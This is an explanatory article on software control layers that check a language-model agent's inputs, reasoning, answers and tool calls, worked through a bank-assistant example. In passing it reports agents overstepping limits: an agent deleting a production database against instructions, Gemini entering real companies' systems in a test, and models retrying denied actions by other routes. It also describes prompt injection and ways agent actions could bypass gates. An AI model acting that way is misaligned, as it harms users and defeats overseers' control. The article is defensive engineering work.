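# Control layers between language models and their users and tools in high-stakes applications

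## What a control layer is and why one is added

A control layer is software that sits between a language model and the people or systems the model affects. It is separate from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It inspects the model's inputs, intermediate text, answers and proposed actions, and unlike a log, it can change what happens next. Researchers and vendors also use the terms guardrails, runtime monitors and policy enforcement.

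A control layer is most needed where a model takes actions as well as producing text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It requests an outside function, such as a payment or a record update, reads the result and continues. Each of these structured requests is a tool call. The program that runs the loop and passes the calls to the tools is the harness.

Take a bank's assistant that reads customers' messages, can send emails and can propose transfers. It has three rules, adapted from an example with which Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies which rules software can enforce on an agent at all:

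1. The assistant never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Transfers to any one recipient on one day never add up to more than a fixed cap.
3. After the customer revokes the assistant's access, the assistant sends nothing further.

Rules like these, in plain language or in code, make up the layer's policy. Software can check the cap and the revocation against records. If the cap is $1,000 and the customer has already sent the recipient $700 today, another $400 breaks the rule, although $400 alone would not. The software adds and compares the amounts, and takes the date from a clock that the model cannot set. If the customer revoked access with a button or a form, her record contains a flag that the software can read. If she only wrote "please stop doing things for me" in a message, no database shows the revocation until someone interprets the sentence.

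The personal-data rule is harder to check because, although looking up the recipient is easy, deciding whether an email contains personal data means judging its content. An account number has a recognisable pattern, but a phrase like "the widow above the bakery on Mill Street" identifies a person without one. The bank therefore needs two kinds of checker. A policy engine, which is a program that evaluates a coded policy and returns a decision without using a language model, suits the cap and the revocation. To check an email's content, the bank needs either a guard model, which is trained to classify text or actions as permitted or not, or a judge, which is a general language model prompted to assess whether the email breaks the rule.

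### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes that her landlord has changed banks, attaches his letter, and asks the assistant to pay the rent and email him a confirmation.

Software can inspect the input, here her message and the letter, before the model reads it. In NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, an input check can reject a text, which stops all further processing, or alter it, for example by masking sensitive data (NVIDIA, *Guardrails Process*). The letter is riskier than her message because someone may have hidden an instruction in it to send the customer's bank statements to a strange address, and the model may follow it as if she had asked. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Tool results carry the same risk, because the harness feeds them back to the model as more text.

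The model then writes its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Software can search that text for signs of problems or steer the reasoning.

The model produces an answer to the customer or a tool call. An answer check examines the text before she sees it. A tool-call check inspects the structured request, here a transfer with a recipient and an amount, before the harness passes it on. Only the tool call moves money, and the answer can be courteous even when the transfer goes to the wrong account.

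The last place to intervene is the hand-off to a human, where the software holds the proposal and sends it to an employee for review. Software can guarantee only part of this step. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, the monitor checks that an approval exists and that the call uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

The path can be divided into input, reasoning, answer, tool call and human hand-off. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* divides it differently, listing five types of check: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Retrieval checks cover documents that the system fetches for the model, dialog checks steer the conversation across turns, and execution checks cover tool calls. The list has no separate type for the chain of thought or the human reviewer. According to the same documentation, the most common checks are input and output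 checks, which cover what an assistant reads and says rather than what it does.

### The gate and its two errors

A gate is the point in a control layer where a proposed answer or action waits for a decision before it takes effect. The gate can allow a rent payment unchanged, alter an email to mask an account number, block a transfer because the customer has revoked access, or escalate an unusual transfer to an employee.

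Not every design has all four. Ray's gate takes the effects that have already occurred, the proposed action and any judges' scores, and returns allow, block or substitute. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model at Amazon's AWS AI Labs to return one of five levels (pass, monitor, verify, modify, block), though in their main tests only "block" stopped a call. A "verify" verdict offers protection only if the harness has some way to verify. The case for more than two outcomes is that a monitor often has to guess where a piece of data came from and what the user intended. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor limited to yes or no must lean towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks.

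When the gate alters an output, the new version must also obey the rules. An email with its account number removed may still name the customer and her debts. Blocking an action also affects what the agent does next. If the gate blocks a rent transfer without notifying the agent, the agent may go on to tell the landlord that the rent is on its way. If the agent is notified, it may try to make the transfer another way. Developers therefore need closed-loop tests, in which the agent runs with the gate active, to measure both the gate's decisions and the agent's reactions to being blocked.

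A gate can fail in two directions:

miss rate = violations let through ÷ all violations

false-block rate = permitted answers or actions stopped ÷ all permitted answers or actions

A gate that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Typically, a judge returns a score and the bank picks a threshold above which the gate blocks. A higher threshold means fewer false blocks and more misses. Ray shows that, for a fixed stream of proposals, there is a best attainable trade-off between these two errors, which no combination of judges working from the same information can beat. To do better than that, the bank has to give the judge better information.

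The rates also mislead if one forgets how rare violations are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 proposed emails break the personal-data rule, and a gate has a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate. It stops 90 bad emails and lets 10 through, but it also stops 1,998 good ones. About 96% of its stops are therefore mistakes, and an employee must review every one that it escalates. Retries, by contrast, increase the risk from misses. If a gate misses 5% of violating calls and an attacker can make twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Shang and colleagues therefore score whole episodes. They count an attack as successful if one violating call executes before any block, because a later block does not undo it.

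### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to impose the bank's rules is to write them into the prompt, the text that the harness gives the model. This helps and is worth doing, but the prompt can't stop the harness from carrying out a forbidden transfer if the model proposes one anyway. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this use of prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement. Its main example is an agent that deleted a production database although its user had clearly told it to make no changes. Access control on the database could have blocked the command regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

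Models can go wrong even without an attacker. A missing file or a dead web page, Baracaldo notes, can lead an agent to carry out unauthorised reconnaissance, and a model may disregard the limits set on it to finish a task. Attackers can exploit a more basic weakness. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Databases face a similar-looking attack, in which text typed into a form is run as a command, but engineers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reports that the NCSC therefore advised putting resources into limiting the damage.

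When Shang and colleagues put the policy in the prompt of Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, at least one violating call still executed in 13 to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke one. The model also refused about 9% of harmless requests, so a prompt produces false blocks too. Without the policy, the share of violating episodes was over 98%, but that figure is not very informative because the researchers had built the episodes from violating calls that an agent without the policy proposed.

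*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how a model that tries to follow an organisation's rules can still break them because it lacks the facts needed to apply them. For example, a model given a rule about approved recipients has to guess who is approved if it doesn't have the list. In the paper's experiment, adding the organisation's general rules to the prompt, but not the relevant facts about particular people and files, reduced violations from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122.

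A control layer often contains a language model too, such as a guard model or judge, with the same weaknesses as the assistant. The trained guard in *AgentPolicyForge* still let about 8% of attacks through. A separate gate is still useful because it enforces the guard's decision. The guard may misjudge an email, but once the gate returns "block", the email stays unsent whatever the assistant writes next. The bank can also test and retrain the guard without changing the assistant. Baracaldo recommends using deterministic enforcement wherever a rule is precise enough, keeping models for rules that are inherently vague, and avoiding having a model guard itself. This seems right, and it means the cap belongs in a policy engine.

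### What high stakes add

A user can ignore a chatbot's poor film recommendation, but the bank's assistant cannot recall an email or, often, a payment, so checking afterwards is too late. Irreversibility also limits which rules a gate can enforce. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot reverse a payment if no confirmation comes, and blocking payments in advance would also stop customers who would have confirmed.

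Legal duties are a further difference. Baracaldo excludes laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, from the policies that a machine can currently enforce, because someone must first break them down into concrete rules. The operator may also have to persuade others that the result is good enough, for example with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All this assumes the operator wants the layer to work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found commercial technology in production for fifteen, but concluded that this readiness holds only where the company deploying the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable adversaries.

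The harm also reaches people outside the conversation. If the assistant emails one customer's details to a stranger, that customer had no chance to object. But a high-stakes gate should not always block when in doubt, because blocking can also cause harm. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules in medicine, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who is not normally hers, because refusing access could kill him. Designers also have to choose between blocking and allowing actions when the check itself crashes or goes offline. A gate is said to fail closed if it then blocks everything, and to fail open if it lets everything through. A bank would normally choose to fail closed for a transfer, whereas a hospital has to weigh what the delay would do to the patient.

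### Three meanings of "reasoning control"

The phrase "reasoning control" is common in this field but has no settled meaning. Some people use it to mean steering the model's reasoning while it runs. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) uses the magnitude of a model's internal activations to estimate how intensely it is reasoning, then gives extra computation to the layers that matter most or picks the most intensely reasoned of several responses. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) uses the phrase for the effort or depth setting in a call to a reasoning model, and advises developers to set it explicitly because otherwise the provider's default applies silently. Both aim at better or cheaper answers, and neither would stop an action such as a transfer.

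Others mean checking an answer's logic. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a fact-checking component in NVIDIA's toolkit. The component gives a language model a piece of evidence and a draft answer, and the model replies yes or no to whether the evidence supports the answer. The models tested were right about 80% of the time on a test set where half the answers were unsupported. Even a perfect check of this kind would pass an email that lists a customer's debts accurately but is addressed to the wrong person.

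In the remaining sense, reasoning control separates the model's decision from its execution. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, an opinion article by the engineering executive Varun Raj, describes a move from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act". Raj offers no measurements. The gate on tool calls is this boundary, and the cap and revocation rules depend on it. The bank's assistant could also use the other two mechanisms, to reason more carefully about an ambiguous request and to check that what it tells the customer follows from her records.

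### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a checkpoint that no program can avoid dates from the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force convened on how users with different security clearances could share one computer, assuming some of them were malicious. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised types of reference. The mechanism had to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough to be analysed and tested completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time did not meet these requirements. Its memory checks did not apply while the supervisor program ran, and the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, was far too large to count as the monitor.

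A gate that adds up transfers can meet the size requirement, but a guard model with 14 billion parameters, like the one Shang and colleagues trained, is too large. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to agents by keeping models out of the gate's decisions entirely, and does not claim that the principles are new.

Runtime verification, a field that took its name from a 2001 workshop, provides a way to build checks on a running program. Its practitioners derive a monitor from a formal statement of a property, feed it the program's events and get a verdict on that run. This takes far less work than proving something about every possible run, but the verdict covers only the run observed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the method to agents. Its rules cover model calls, messages between agents and tool dispatches, whereas older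 monitors checked machine instructions.

NeMo Guardrails (2023) was among the first toolkits to package checks for language models. It works as a proxy between user and model, matching each message to conversation flows that the developer has written. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on it alone, especially for safety. A proxy of this kind covers the conversation, but an agent with tools needs what security engineers call complete mediation, meaning that every consequential action must pass the gate before it reaches the outside world. Even a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls may fall short because, as *Kairos* points out, it sees only the actions that an agent declares. If the bank's assistant can also run code, a script may connect directly to a mail server and send a message without passing the gate on the email tool.

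## Where the layer sits and how it is connected

There are five common places for a bank to install the software that applies its rules. A wrapper is code in the bank's own application that surrounds each call to the model. A hook is a function that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. A gateway is a server between the bank's applications and the companies that supply its models. A tool proxy is a server between the agent and the systems it acts on, such as the payment system. The fifth place is a module in the serving engine, the program that loads the model's weights and generates its text.

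| Placement | What it can inspect | What it can stop | Who controls it | How an action can go round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the application | Prompts and outputs of the calls it surrounds | A prompt, or an output before the application uses it | The application's developers | Code that calls the model without the wrapper |
| Hook in the harness | Each proposed tool call, its arguments and the session's state | A tool call before it runs | Whoever runs the harness | A script that a permitted tool starts |
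| Gateway in front of the model | Prompts and outputs of every application connected to it | A request to a model, or the response | A central platform or security team | An application with its own key to the model supplier |
| Proxy in front of the tools | Calls to the tools and the data they return | A call before it takes effect, or data before the model reads it | The team that owns the data | A direct connection to the system behind the proxy |
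| Module in the serving engine | Each piece of text as the model produces it, and the model's internal activations | Text during generation | Whoever hosts the model, often an outside supplier | A switch to another model or host |

The wrapper is the easiest to add because it needs no new server. AI SDK's *Language Model Middleware* describes a function that takes a model and some checking code and returns a model that the application uses as before. The checking code can change the request, the finished answer or the stream of text. But if a colleague later adds a feature that calls the original model directly, the bank's rules won't apply to it, and nobody will see an error because the feature still works.

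A hook is a better place to enforce the cap on transfers, because it receives the recipient and the amount as structured data. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that a company can embed in its own application. Its hooks can deny a tool call or require confirmation for a call that would otherwise be allowed. If the assistant is allowed to run operating-system commands, however, the hooks can inspect a command but can't track everything the command then does.

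A gateway lets one team check the traffic of every application in the bank, but it is a poor place to control payments. A tool call passes through it as part of the model's output, and the payment system's reply reaches it only if the harness includes that reply in the next prompt.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, present a detailed design for a tool proxy, based on one that their employer, Redpanda Data, runs in production. The proxy translates each call into an action, a resource and a set of fields, then permits it, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. It can also narrow a query before sending it on and remove records or fields from the reply. For example, an assistant that asks for a customer's address can receive her record with her debts removed.

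The researchers tested a simplified version with agents built on four models, in imitations of two business systems. All the agents in the main comparison had data-handling rules in their prompts. Without the proxy, 57.6% of trials failed, meaning that protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. With the proxy, 0.2% failed. This comparison somewhat overstates the proxy's benefit, because a trial counted as a failure even if the agent only read a protected field, and the proxy is designed to remove such fields. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with the proxy, but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. In four final answers, the agents still worked out an exact protected value that the proxy had never shown them.

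A proxy like this needs a description of each field in a tool's output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared their output format. For the rest, the bank's engineers would have to write the descriptions themselves and keep them current.

A module in the serving engine works closest to the model. It can rule out particular words during generation or read the model's activations, and layers placed elsewhere normally can't do either. A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually can't install such a module. The module also has no access to what a tool does afterwards.

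No single placement covers everything the bank's assistant does. The cap, the revocation and the check on outgoing emails belong in the harness or the tool proxy, since sending an email is a tool call. But the answer the customer reads on screen never passes through a tool proxy, so the bank also needs a wrapper or a gateway to check it.

### Closing the other routes

Complete mediation depends on the whole network, not only on the gate's code. The most useful step is to keep credentials away from the agent. If only the tool proxy holds the password to the payment system, a script the agent writes can connect to that system but cannot move money. Network rules can close the routes that need no password, such as a public web form, by letting the agent's machine reach only the proxy and the gateway. Deleting a tool from the list the model reads is not enough because the tool may remain callable,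 as Millstone and colleagues point out. The proxy must also take the caller's identity from the platform and not from the call itself, or an agent could escape its narrow policy by giving another name.

Engineers may wrongly believe they have closed every route. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model entered the protected systems of three real companies during a security test. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the testing company Irregular had invented a target for the model to attack, but the target's name matched a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. In one run Gemini tried passwords until one worked, and in two others it used credentials it found in public repositories. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that it did no damage. Sabin's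 *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google was one of the few AI labs that had not yet disclosed a similar lapse.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts such events at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Clean test runs are weak evidence against a fault that rare, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000 there is about a 74% chance of seeing no incident in 3,000 runs. Monitoring was also difficult, because the permitted actions in a hacking test look like attacks.

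In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of Coralogix, lists the missing controls as network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent check before execution. His team builds guardrails for agents, so he has a commercial interest in that answer, but it fits the facts. An engineer who had tried to open a public website from inside the test environment would have found the unintended access before any model ran. The bank can run the same test from its assistant's machine and repeat it after every network change. Irregular says it has fixed the known faults, but a critic quoted by The Record objected that outsiders could not verify this.

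### The order of checks and rules

When several checks run in one place, their order affects the result. In AI SDK, the first check in the developer's list wraps the second, which wraps the model, so a request passes through the first check first and the answer passes through it last. Suppose the first step masks account numbers in both directions and the second writes a log. The log receives the masked request but the raw answer. If the developer swaps the steps, the log receives the raw request and the masked answer. Neither order keeps account numbers out of the log, so the logging step needs its own masking.

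A cache, which stores answers for reuse, can cause a less visible fault. If it stores answers after they have been checked, it later returns them without running the check again, even if the current policy would block them.

Millstone and colleagues try to make the order of rules irrelevant by fixing the sequence of stages and, within each stage, combining rules so that the strictest result applies. For example, they apply the lower of two limits on the number of records, and allow only the fields that appear on both of two lists of permitted fields. They prove that, under conditions that include complete mediation, adding a restriction never gives the agent more access. Masks on free text are harder to combine because they can overlap, so the proxy runs them in a fixed sequence.

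Agentao relies on order instead. Its permission function takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns allow, prompt or deny, where "prompt" means that a person or the surrounding application must confirm the call. A rule matches when its conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state all hold. The function works through the sources of policy as follows:

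1. If the call breaks a built-in safety check, deny it.
2. If the session is read-only and the tool can change something, deny it.
3. If any deny rule for this particular run matches, deny the call.
4. Go through the rules of the host, which is the application that embeds Agentao, and return the outcome of the first rule that matches.
5. If none matches, do the same with the rules of the session's permission mode, such as "workspace-write" or "full-access".
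6. If there is still no match, prompt if the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allow.

Suppose the bank's first host rule allows transfers below $500, and its second denies every transfer after a customer has revoked access. A $400 transfer for a customer who has revoked access matches the first rule, so the function returns "allow" and never reaches the second. The bank has to put the revocation rule among the deny rules in step 3, where no later permission can override it.

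The last step is a weakness for high-stakes use, because a registered tool runs at once if no rule mentions it and its description doesn't ask for confirmation. If the bank added a tool for changing customers' addresses and forgot to write a rule, the assistant could use it freely. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and the harness does reject tools it doesn't recognise. But the design by Millstone and colleagues has a better default for a bank, because it denies every call that lacks an explicit permit.

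In one of Agentao's worked examples, a support desk's gate sends a reply automatically if the call carries a confidence of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number itself. "Prompt" does not help in an overnight job because nobody is there to answer, so the host has to decide such cases in advance. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how accurately the function enforces a policy.

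### Streaming and latency

Chat applications normally display an answer while the model is still writing it. A check on the whole answer can run only after the model has finished, and by then the user has read most of it. AI SDK leaves streaming guardrails to the developer, with a comment that this makes them difficult. Millstone and colleagues evaluated only complete responses.

The safe course is to hold back the entire answer until the check is done. At 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, a 300-token answer then appears after six seconds, plus the time for the check. The bank could instead hold back only the most recent text. A buffer as long as an account number will catch one that arrives in two pieces, which a check on each piece would miss. It won't reliably catch "the widow above the bakery on Mill Street", because whether that phrase gives away a secret may depend on a sentence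 much earlier or later. An application can also show text immediately and delete it if a later check fails, but by then the wrong person may have read it. A reasonable compromise is to stream only in conversations where the assistant has not opened a customer's record. Tool calls are easier to check, because the harness can't run one until it has the complete arguments.

Each check also takes time, and an agent incurs the delay at every step. Suppose a coded rule takes 5 milliseconds and a guard model takes 400. If both check every call and every result in a task with 15 tool calls, the guard model adds 12 seconds and the coded rule adds 0.15. If independent checks run in parallel, the wait is only as long as the slowest check. Even then, if each of four checks independently takes over a second one time in a hundred, about 4% of steps will have at least one such delay. An input check can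 also run while the model begins its answer, provided that nothing leaves the application until the check finishes.

A human reviewer is slower than any of these. Assaraf told Help Net Security that requiring approval for every action on live systems makes agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends letting approved read-only queries run automatically and keeping human approval for irreversible or far-reaching actions.

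### Retries, sessions and policy versions

Networks lose messages, so programs repeat requests. Suppose the gate allows the rent transfer and the payment system executes it, but the confirmation never arrives. If the harness sends the call again, the landlord gets paid twice, even though each payment on its own may be within the rules. Engineers usually prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with the request so that the payment system can recognise a repeat. Agentao gives each tool call a stable identifier, which could serve as the key when the harness repeats a call. That identifier won't help if the model sees that the transfer timed out and proposes a new one, because the new call has a new identifier. The bank should tie the key to the customer's instruction, in this case to pay one month's rent.

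Agents also retry after a refusal. When Agentao denies a call, it returns a message telling the model not to attempt the same action by other means. The model may ignore that message, like any other instruction in a prompt, so the gate still has to be able to block such attempts.

Several calls in the same turn can together exceed the cap. Suppose the customer has already sent $700 of her $1,000 cap, and the model proposes two more transfers of $200 in one turn. Either one alone would bring the total to $900. In the algorithm that Jin and colleagues publish, the harness approves or rejects every call in a turn before it executes any of them, so a simple cap rule would approve both and the total would reach $1,100. To prevent this, the gate must reserve the first $200 before it checks the second transfer.

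The running total also has to outlast the conversation. If the gate keeps it in the session's memory, anyone with the customer's password can reset it by opening a new session. The total belongs in a database that all sessions share and that the agent cannot edit. Agentao stores the active permissions with a paused session. The customer may revoke access during the pause, so the harness must read her record again when the session resumes and not rely on the stored copy. Millstone and colleagues did not evaluate rules that depend on past events, so their low failure rate is no evidence about the cap.

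Rules change for different reasons than software does. If the cap is a constant in the application's code, the bank has to release new software to lower it during a wave of fraud. If the policy is stored separately, compliance staff can change it in minutes. The gate must then record which version it applied to each decision, so that the bank can later explain why it allowed a payment. A wrong rule takes effect everywhere at once, so the bank should test each version first and keep the previous one ready.

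The policy can change while a call waits for approval. For example, the gate might hold a transfer at noon, the bank might lower the cap at three, and an employee might approve the transfer at five. According to Millstone and colleagues, Redpanda's production system ties each approval to the exact request, the approver and the policy version. Their released prototype does not cancel a pending request when the policy changes. For payments, the cautious solution is to run the gate again at five under the new cap. The payment system must also recognise the repeat if the proxy sends the released call twice.

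### When the layer is down

Suppose a transfer must pass a gateway, a policy engine and a tool proxy, each available 99.9% of the time, and a guard model available 99.5% of the time. If the layer fails closed and the failures are independent, transfers work only when all four components do:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.992

The layer is thus available about 99.2% of the time. In a 30-day month it blocks all transfers for nearly six hours, even if the model and the payment system never fail. The guard model causes most of this outage. Adding a second copy of the guard model that fails independently of the first would cut the outage to about 2.2 hours. A second copy in the same data centre may help much less, because one power cut can stop both.

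Failing open would avoid the interruption. Suppose the 100,000 proposed emails in the earlier example, 100 of which break the personal-data rule, are a month's traffic and are spread evenly. About 800 would leave unchecked during the outages, and on average fewer than one of those would break the rule. A working gate with a 10% miss rate lets ten violations through. Failing open therefore adds few violations if they are no more common during outages than at other times. That condition fails if an attacker can overload the guard model, because the attacker can then cause an outage and send every malicious request during it.

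The bank can make a different choice for each part of the layer. While the guard model is down, the policy engine can keep enforcing the cap and the revocation, and most emails can wait in a queue for an hour. A failure in the policy engine is more serious. The proxy that Millstone and colleagues describe blocks the call if it cannot establish the agent's identity, load the policy or evaluate it.

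### The layer as a target

A gateway may hold the keys to all of the bank's model accounts, and customers' messages pass through it in readable form. A tool proxy holds the passwords to the systems behind it, so the agent never needs them. But this concentration also means that an intruder who takes over the layer gains far more than one who tricks the assistant. The published designs do not protect against such a takeover. Millstone and colleagues exclude compromised proxies from the threats they consider, along with supply-chain attacks, in which the intruder tampers with software before its users install it. Jin and colleagues assume that the enforcement software is trustworthy.

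In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that developers use to send requests to different suppliers' models. In March they published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. The security company Hudson Rock later linked part of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that exposure does not prove a breach.

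The stolen material included keys to AI services and gateway configurations, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. Removing the malicious package did not end the danger, because a stolen key works until its owner revokes it. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the researcher Kiran Raj notes that the same group had recently attacked security scanners too, and that such tools run where valuable credentials are likely to be found.

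In the second attack, on 21 October, another malicious release was available on PyPI for just under two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The malware also tried to extract credentials from the gateway's own database, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

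LiteLLM's later account of the intrusion, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces it to a key that the company had exposed in May and failed to revoke. LiteLLM had first believed that the attacker took access tokens from the logs of its internal gateway. Such logs are still a valid concern, because LiteLLM had seen cases in which a coding assistant included a user's access token in a response, and a gateway that logs responses would store that token.

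More accurate checks would not have prevented either theft, because the attackers did not need to get a request past them. Ordinary security measures matter more. The bank can keep model keys and payment passwords in separate components, limit what each key can do, and practise replacing all of them quickly. This practice would also let the bank measure how long its assistants would be offline if it had to shut down the gateway. The bank should also install a specific, tested version of the gateway rather than the latest. In October, the download labels that always point to the latest build delivered the malicious one, while earlier versions remained safe.

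## Classifiers and model judges

Even a gate that nothing can bypass needs a verdict to enforce. For a content rule, such as the bank's rule on personal data, a guard model or judge scores the content, and the verdict depends on whether the score crosses the bank's threshold.

### How a model produces a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train many guard models on labelled examples to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. A judge needs only a prompt. Ray asked each judge to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a proposed action was to violate a policy, and divided the reply by 100. A reply without a usable number received a score of 0.5, so a gate that blocks at 0.5 would stop the action (fail closed), while one that blocks at 0.7 would let it through (fail open).

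Scoring the protected model's own activations takes less computation than running a separate classifier, because the model already computes them to write its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built linear probes for Anthropic's Claude models. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe produces a new score after every token, one odd word could stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers average the probe's output over 16 tokens during training and use a running average once the probe is deployed.

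A model can also assess its own conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the processed conversation is still in memory and the assessment is only a few tokens long. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower than 22%. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment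 only flags conversations for later review and other safeguards do the blocking, so Baracaldo's advice against letting a model guard itself applies less here.

### How a threshold turns a score into a decision

Suppose sending a forbidden email costs the bank 99 times as much as blocking a permitted one. If the probability of a violation is p, allowing the email has an expected cost of 99p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The gate should therefore block the email whenever p is above 1%.

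This rule works only if a score of 0.01 means that one such email in a hundred is a violation, and guard scores are often less reliable than that. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model for finance, medicine and law, measures the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. For Aegis-Guard-D, an open guard from 2024, the gap was 13.3 percentage points on financial prompts and 22.0 on financial responses. The bank therefore has to choose its threshold by testing the guard on labelled examples.

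Developers can choose a classifier's threshold by first limiting either false blocks or misses. Cunningham and colleagues mostly start with false blocks. They set a threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then measure how many attacks succeed. Ray starts with misses, choosing a threshold that should keep them below a target, and then counts the permitted actions that the gate stops. Starting with misses makes more sense for an irreversible action, but it requires examples of real violations, which are much scarcer than ordinary traffic.

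Published comparisons often give neither error rate. Many report F1, which combines the two kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + falsely flagged)

F1 is a poor guide for setting a threshold, although *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that scores guards separately on prompts, reasoning and final responses, describes it as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. On a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts, a guard that misses 200 unsafe texts and falsely flags 50 safe ones has an F1 of 86.5%. A guard that misses 50 and falsely flags 250 has an F1 of 86.4%. On the 100,000 emails in the earlier example, of which 100 break the rule, the first guard would stop about 5,000 permitted emails and the second about 25,000.

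Another common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted action, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. AUC measures how well a guard ranks cases across all thresholds, but a guard can rank cases well and still use a bad threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, the competing Qwen3Guard had the best average on a related ranking measure but a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard on two sets of prompts.

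### Open guard models

Early open guards missed many unsafe prompts and responses. *ExpGuard* includes results for the original Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. Llama Guard missed an average of 40.5% of unsafe prompts across six public test sets and 58.2% of unsafe responses across five. Its miss rate on individual prompt sets ranged from 16.5% to 61.0%, so the rate on one test set is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

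Newer guards do better, and some are much smaller. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that reached an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts. That is within 1.7 points of the best model in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. The smaller guard responded up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on large language models. At that speed, the bank could check every email and tool result with little delay.

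False blocks remain a problem. *Exstill* (2026) compares the developer's own Polyglot-DC guards with four public ones. Polyglot-DC2-Guard had a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, against 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest rate, 6.8%, but its F1 on English text was 13 to 15 points below that of the larger Qwen3Guard. If the bank's emails resembled the test items, even Llama Guard 4 would block about 6,800 of every 100,000 permitted ones. *Safety Reconstructed* points to words typical of prompt injection as one cause. When harmless prompts contained more of these words, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite raised more false alarms, while LLaDA-Guard raised none.

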